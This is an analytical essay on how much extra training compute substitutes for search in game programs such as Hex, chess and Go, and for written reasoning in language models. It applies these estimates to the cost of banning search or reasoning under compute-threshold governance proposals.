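In Hex, $\beta$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 1.18, so training should take about 54% of the total. Villalobos and Atkinson's figures give 62% for weak programs and 41% for strong ones. The best split stays near half even though the exchange rate changes a lot, and moderate errors in the rate don't affect the advice much. For the rule to apply, the trade has to hold only near the developer's current plan. Epoch AI warns that the rule fails where the possible savings have run out, and that real developers can't know in advance how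 much their systems will be used.

The rule also shows how much more computation a ban requires than the best plan. For the Hex program with 10¹⁶ operations of training, a 64-node search is the right amount if the program will make about 270 million moves. Training and play then take 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations together. Under a ban, the same strength over the same number of moves takes 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 19 times as many, and almost all of them are for training.

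The extra compute required by a ban on search shrinks as the program plays more moves. At 10 billion moves, the program without search uses about as much total compute as the original 64-node program, though a mixture of more training and less search would use less than either. Above roughly 580 billion moves, the plan that uses the least compute at the Hex rate has no search. A developer expecting that much use would train for longer anyway, so a ban would add no compute.

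### The dispute between Gwern and Byrnes

In an online exchange in 2021, Gwern disputed a claim by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes that some kinds of information processing can't be turned into standard neural network operations without an enormous loss of performance. Byrnes had given tree search as an example. Gwern replied that search mostly corrects occasional blind spots in the network's choice of move. He expected that a larger version of MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, could play without search as well as MuZero does with it, given "another order or three of compute", though he said the exact scaling exponent for Go was unknown.

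The guess of one to three orders of magnitude means 10 to 1,000 times the compute. Gwern recalled that MuZero's tests used at most 800 simulations per move. Replacing 800 nodes takes about 290 times the training at the Hex rate and about 490 times at the highest rate estimated from KataGo, so the guess is reasonable if those rates apply all the way down to a single node. It looks too low for the much larger searches in AlphaGo Zero's tournament, where most of the estimates are above 1,000. Gwern also claimed more broadly that longer training can efficiently replace anything a tree search does, which goes beyond the evidence. Jones tested searches of up to 512 nodes on one board, and the reanalysis found that the trade stops near perfect play.

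Gwern also argued that most of the benefit of search comes from the first few iterations. Chess provides some support for this, since half of the strength that search added to Braun's network came from the first 100 of 100,000 nodes. In Go, however, KataGo gained far more between eight nodes and 512 than from its first eight, so a very short search would have missed most of the benefit.

Another commenter objected that the paper introducing MuZero did not test it in chess or Go without search, that AlphaGo Zero's raw network was weak, and that the Hex result did not seem to apply. The commenter cited a later DeepMind study of planning in which MuZero, trained on 9×9 Go, played below the level of a strong amateur program when run without search. The study also found that looking just two steps ahead was often enough for strong play, even in Go, and that planning was most useful during training.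 These findings support Gwern's view that deep search is often unnecessary, but they show that removing search altogether can make play much weaker.

Whether AlphaGo Zero's raw network was weak depends on the comparison. It was close in strength to a program that had beaten a professional, but by its rating it would score only about one point in 210,000 games against the version with search. More importantly, the commenter's evidence was about existing networks, while Gwern was predicting what a larger network with more training could do, so a weak raw network doesn't refute his prediction. The objection about Hex was stronger, because in 2021 nobody had measured the exchange rate in Go, and the comparison of two KataGo networks is still only a rough substitute.

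Gwern's counterexample to Byrnes was TreeQN, a network with a small tree search built into its layers. Byrnes agreed that he should tone down his claim, but noted that people had deliberately put the tree structure there. Hubinger and colleagues also describe TreeQN as an optimizer by design, but say that a sufficiently flexible network might learn a similar procedure. Later evidence of look-ahead in Leela's network, which has no built-in tree, makes that more plausible. Replacing search with a network still takes substantial computation, though the amount varies with the design. DeepMind's largest chess transformer used nearly as much arithmetic as AlphaZero's 400-node search, whereas Leela-CF came within 100 rating points of the same AlphaZero using about a fiftieth of the operations.

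## Whether language models show the same trade

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and runs its network once for each token, so it spends more computation on a question if it writes out intermediate steps before answering. These steps are called a chain of thought, and a model trained to write long ones is called a reasoning model. A model can also spend more computation through repeated sampling, in which it answers the same question many times and some procedure picks one of the answers. The Hex rate, at which ten times the training replaces about fifteen times the search, may not apply to either method, because neither is a tree search over exact positions.

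### A language model that searches at chess

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a case halfway between the two. Its main model has the architecture of Google's Gemini language models and 2.7 billion parameters, but was trained only on board games written as text. Given a chess position, the model lists legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, then names the best one. It can also write out the position that follows a move, so a tree search can look ahead without a separate program to apply the rules.

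| Simulations per move | Chess Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | – |
| 100 | 2,988 | 65 |
| 250 | 3,088 | 100 |
| 500 | 3,131 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 26 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 52 |

Search added 286 points in all, or about 87 per tenfold increase. The first 100 simulations added only 65, whereas Braun's chess network gained at least 450 from its first 100 nodes, even after a correction for the rating scale. The gain was probably smaller partly because the language model compares all legal moves before any search begins, and partly because each evaluation is slow, so the search explored 16 lines at once. Braun's network lost about 235 points when it did the same at 100 nodes, and Schultz and colleagues found that exploring fewer lines at once always gave better play.

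They calibrated the ratings to Stockfish's results in blitz chess, although their program took 40 seconds per move for 100 simulations and 12 minutes for 2,000. The ratings therefore don't show how the program would do in a real blitz game, but the rows can still be compared with each other.

A smaller model, with one billion parameters, gives a rough estimate of how much training improved play. It played 55 points below the larger model when neither searched and both scored moves the same way. The larger model made 1.9 passes through the data and the smaller one 1.2, so the larger one took about 4.3 times the training compute, a gain of 87 points per tenfold increase. The exchange rate is then about 10, and replacing the 2,000 simulations would take about 1,900 times the training, compared with 640 times at the Hex rate. But this estimate depends on a single small gap. With a gap of 75 points,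 replacing the simulations would take about 250 times the training, and with a gap of 35, about 140,000 times.

Schultz and colleagues also trained the model to write out a search as text. They fine-tuned it on search trees flattened into lines of moves and values. In one continuous output, the model lists its best moves, follows each a few steps, evaluates the resulting positions and carries the results back to the first move. The prompt sets the depth and width of the search. Playing strength rose with the number of tokens, and the model built a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions. In one position it initially ranked a move to d6 highest, then looked one step further along its top three candidates and found that a capture on g6 was the only winning move.

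Written reasoning can therefore replace a tree search, at least in a game where the training data contain correctly worked searches. Most language models learn to reason under less favourable conditions.

### Rules of thumb that descend from Hex

In 2023, before the first reasoning models, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated the trade for several techniques. For most language tasks, they expected 10 to 100 times the compute per answer to make up for a tenfold cut in training. For tasks that take several reasoning steps, they expected 100 to 1,000 times the compute per answer to make up for a hundredfold cut. They did not quantify chain of thought, because they found little data and because developers at the time either used it or didn't, so there were no intermediate amounts to fit a curve to.

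Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, later condensed such estimates into a rule. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he puts the value of ten times the inference compute (the compute used to run a trained model) at 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He gives the formula

$$\text{effective OOMs} = \text{OOMs of pre-training} + 0.7 \times \text{OOMs of inference}$$

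where OOM stands for order of magnitude. By this formula, ten times the training replaces $10^{1/0.7}$, or about 27, times the inference. A ban that cuts inference by a factor $S$ takes $S^{0.7}$ times the training to make up for, compared with $S^{0.85}$ in Hex.

The two exponents are close, but this is weak evidence that language models behave like Hex programs, because Ord based his range on Jones and on Villalobos and Atkinson, whose tree-search estimate also came from Jones's data and code. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) keeps the range but cites only Villalobos and Atkinson, and adds that gains often stop after a few orders of magnitude. In another essay, *How well does RL scale*, Ord interprets both sources as showing that 1,000 times the inference matches 100 times the training. At Jones's rate, 225 times the inference would match it.

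### Measurements on reasoning models

The most direct recent comparison is *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), from a fellowship at the Technical Governance Team of MIRI, an institute that works on the risks of advanced AI. The team has proposed prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but this limit would be less effective if developers could compensate by running models for longer on each problem. Ruiloba Portilla grouped public test results by training compute and tokens generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million.

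Ruiloba Portilla gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude.

The factor of 14 counts tokens, while Jones counted operations, so its closeness to the Hex result is misleading. A token from a smaller model takes fewer operations. Villalobos and Atkinson give a rule of thumb that the compute for one evaluation grows roughly as the square root of training compute. By that rule, each token from the models with more training would take about three times as many operations, and the exchange rate in operations would be only about 4.5. The groups also mix models from different developers and dates, and much of the training compute is estimated. If the models with more training were also newer, better methods explain part of their advantage.

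Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in 2025, comes closer to measuring how much extra training would replace decision-time reasoning. The researchers fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models at different amounts of pre-training, then used it to estimate how much pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the reasoning model probably based on it. On GPQA Diamond, the estimate was about 9 times as much. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central figure of 10.

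Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which allowed Epoch AI to divide the gain. About half came from training the model to reason and remained when extended thinking was off. The two halves multiply, so if the whole gain equals a tenfold increase in training, each half equals about a threefold increase. Making up for the loss of extended thinking would therefore take about 3 times the training. Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and at the Hex rate, replacing that much would take 7 to 13 times the training.

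That figure is probably too low for a complete ban, because even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor. Some of its reasoning had presumably moved into the answer. Epoch AI also had to assume that the two Claude models differ mainly in reasoning training.

The next table puts the estimates on one scale. The last column assumes each rate holds over a hundredfold cut, which is a larger cut than some of the data cover.

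| Source | Inference replaced by ten times the training | Training needed to replace a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15× | 50× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, most language tasks | 10–100× | 10–100× |
| Ord's formula in Forethought | 27× | 25× |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA Diamond, in tokens | 14× | 53× |
| Epoch AI, Claude's extended thinking, in tokens | 100–400× | 6–10× |

Most of these estimates, like the Hex rate, imply that making up for a hundredfold cut in decision-time compute takes tens of times as much training. The Claude estimate is the only one that switches reasoning off in a single model, and it gives the lowest figure. But it concerns early reasoning models, and Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens a model can use before its score stops rising has generally grown since then. A ban on reasoning today would therefore remove more useful reasoning, and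 making up for it would probably take more training in total, even if the rate at which training replaces reasoning hasn't changed.

### Where more reasoning stops helping

Reasoning that does not raise a model's score can be cut without extra training to make up for it. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models of every release period, and in most periods the model that generated the most tokens did not score highest. These plateaus cast doubt on an example Ord calculated from his formula, in which a model trained with 10²⁴ operations matches one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times the inference.

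The benefit of additional reasoning also varies between tasks. OpenAI released two open models together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger trained with about nine times the compute. The larger model scored higher throughout. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. The additive formula that Villalobos and Atkinson fitted to Hex would predict equal gains for both models. A single exchange rate for language models would therefore hide large differences between tasks.

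About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no benefit from reasoning. Tests with little improvement include one that asks the model to guess where a photograph was taken and one that judges creative writing. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters. In its results, one version of Alibaba's Qwen model did better with thinking switched off when given one worked example, and Google's Gemma 4 did equally well either way on four tasks it had nearly mastered. The paper's explanation is that long reasoning introduces variations in format that can spoil an otherwise correct answer.

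Token counts can also overstate deliberation, because a longer task needs a longer output even if the model deliberates no more per page. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* counts a gain as inference scaling only if the model's cost rises relative to what a person would cost for the same work. By that standard, part of the apparent growth in deliberation is growth in the size of the tasks, and a ban on deliberation would not remove that part.

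### Models denied their written reasoning

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, tested what an already trained reasoning model loses without its usual thinking. Their main model, with 32 billion parameters, normally writes a long thinking section of trial and error, then a solution, then the answer. They filled the thinking section with one sentence stating that the thinking was over, so the model went directly to the solution. This only partly prevented it from reasoning before it answered, because it could still work step by step in the solution.

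The model did as well as before on two tests of formal theorem proving while writing less than a third as many tokens. It did worse on mathematics and programming tests with a single attempt, but the gap narrowed with more attempts and closed by the largest number tested, between 16 and 64. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, so a user benefits from the extra attempts only with some way to recognise the right one, such as a program that checks proofs.

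A tight limit on length reversed the result. With about 700 tokens per problem on a set of competition mathematics, the model scored 51.3% without the thinking section and 28.9% with it, because the limit cut the thinking off before it produced an answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports the same pattern for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics. The model solved 87% of the problems within 256 tokens without thinking, but only about 65% within 512 tokens with thinking.

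The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) follows one model across the whole range, on a test of university-level questions with images.

| Limit on thinking | Score |
|---|---|
| No thinking | 68.9% |
| 1,024 tokens | 61.6% |
| 2,000 tokens | 67.7% |
| 4,000 tokens | 72.3% |
| 8,000 tokens | 75.2% |
| 16,000 tokens | 76.0% |

This model scores 7 points lower when it isn't allowed to think, and about 7 points lower still when it can think but is limited to 1,024 tokens. In Hex, equal-strength curves slope steadily downwards, but they would not for such a model, because it does worse with a little thinking than with none. The last doubling of the limit added less than a point, so a developer could halve the highest limit with little loss in score.

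These experiments measure lost accuracy. Converting a 7-point loss into a training multiplier also requires knowing how many points ten times the training adds on the same test. The Skywork experiment doesn't provide that figure because it varied only the thinking, not the training.

### Which way the differences from games push the price

In chess and Hex, a tree search can compute the exact position each move leads to. A language model reasoning about a business plan or a medical case has to predict the consequences itself, and one mistake can spoil everything that follows. This makes deliberation less useful, so less extra training is needed to make up for banning it. The model built by Schultz and colleagues avoided this problem because the rules of chess are easy to learn. It wrote the next position correctly at least 99.6% of the time, even for random boards that never occur in play.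 Models that can run code or check a proof also get exact feedback, so the extra training needed to replace deliberation on those tasks should be closer to the amount needed in games, or above it.

A tree search also needs a reliable estimate of who is winning. Schultz and colleagues consider how to build one for general conversation an open question. Without such an estimate, a model can produce a hundred answers and still pick a bad one, so again its performance suffers less when it isn't allowed to search.

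Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that repeated sampling can replace far more training when answers are easy to check reliably. Where checking is difficult, they put the limit at about 28 times the inference in place of 10 times the training. Where a computer can easily check every answer, as with programs that must pass a test, they estimated that a million times the inference could replace 1,000 times the training. A developer who gave up all those attempts would need about 1,000 times the training to compensate, or about 3 times for each tenfold cut in attempts. Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in the larger estimate, because they extended the curve over twice the range of their data, and success on an easier mathematics test stopped rising with more attempts.

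Developers train language models to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its reasoning ends in a correct answer. The model practises reaching answers through long text and has little reason to learn to answer at once. Switching off its reasoning therefore probably overstates how much performance it would lose if the developer could prepare for a ban on reasoning. In chess, networks designed to play without search became far stronger than AlphaZero's raw network, which shows how much preparation can help. A developer could also let a model reason at length and train it to give the resulting answers directly, much as Anthony and colleagues trained a Hex network on the output of a search.

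A model with its reasoning switched off still benefits from having learned to reason. If reasoning were also banned during training, the developer would lose that benefit too and, by Epoch AI's estimates, would need about 10 times as much training to compensate, instead of about 3 times.

More reinforcement learning would be a poor way to make up the loss. In *How well does RL scale*, Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times the inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the data behind this estimate are thin. If Ord is right that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making longer reasoning productive, it would help even less under a ban, and the developer would have to rely on more pre-training. Epoch AI notes that a pre-training run many orders of magnitude larger than today's may be impossible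 because there isn't enough text.

Finally, a question put to a language model can require any number of steps, whereas a chessboard always has 64 squares. A network passes each token through a fixed number of layers, but written reasoning lets it carry out more steps because later tokens can build on earlier ones. No amount of training can replace written reasoning on some questions. For example, a network of fixed size that must answer at once will fail to predict what an arbitrary program prints after a large enough number of steps.
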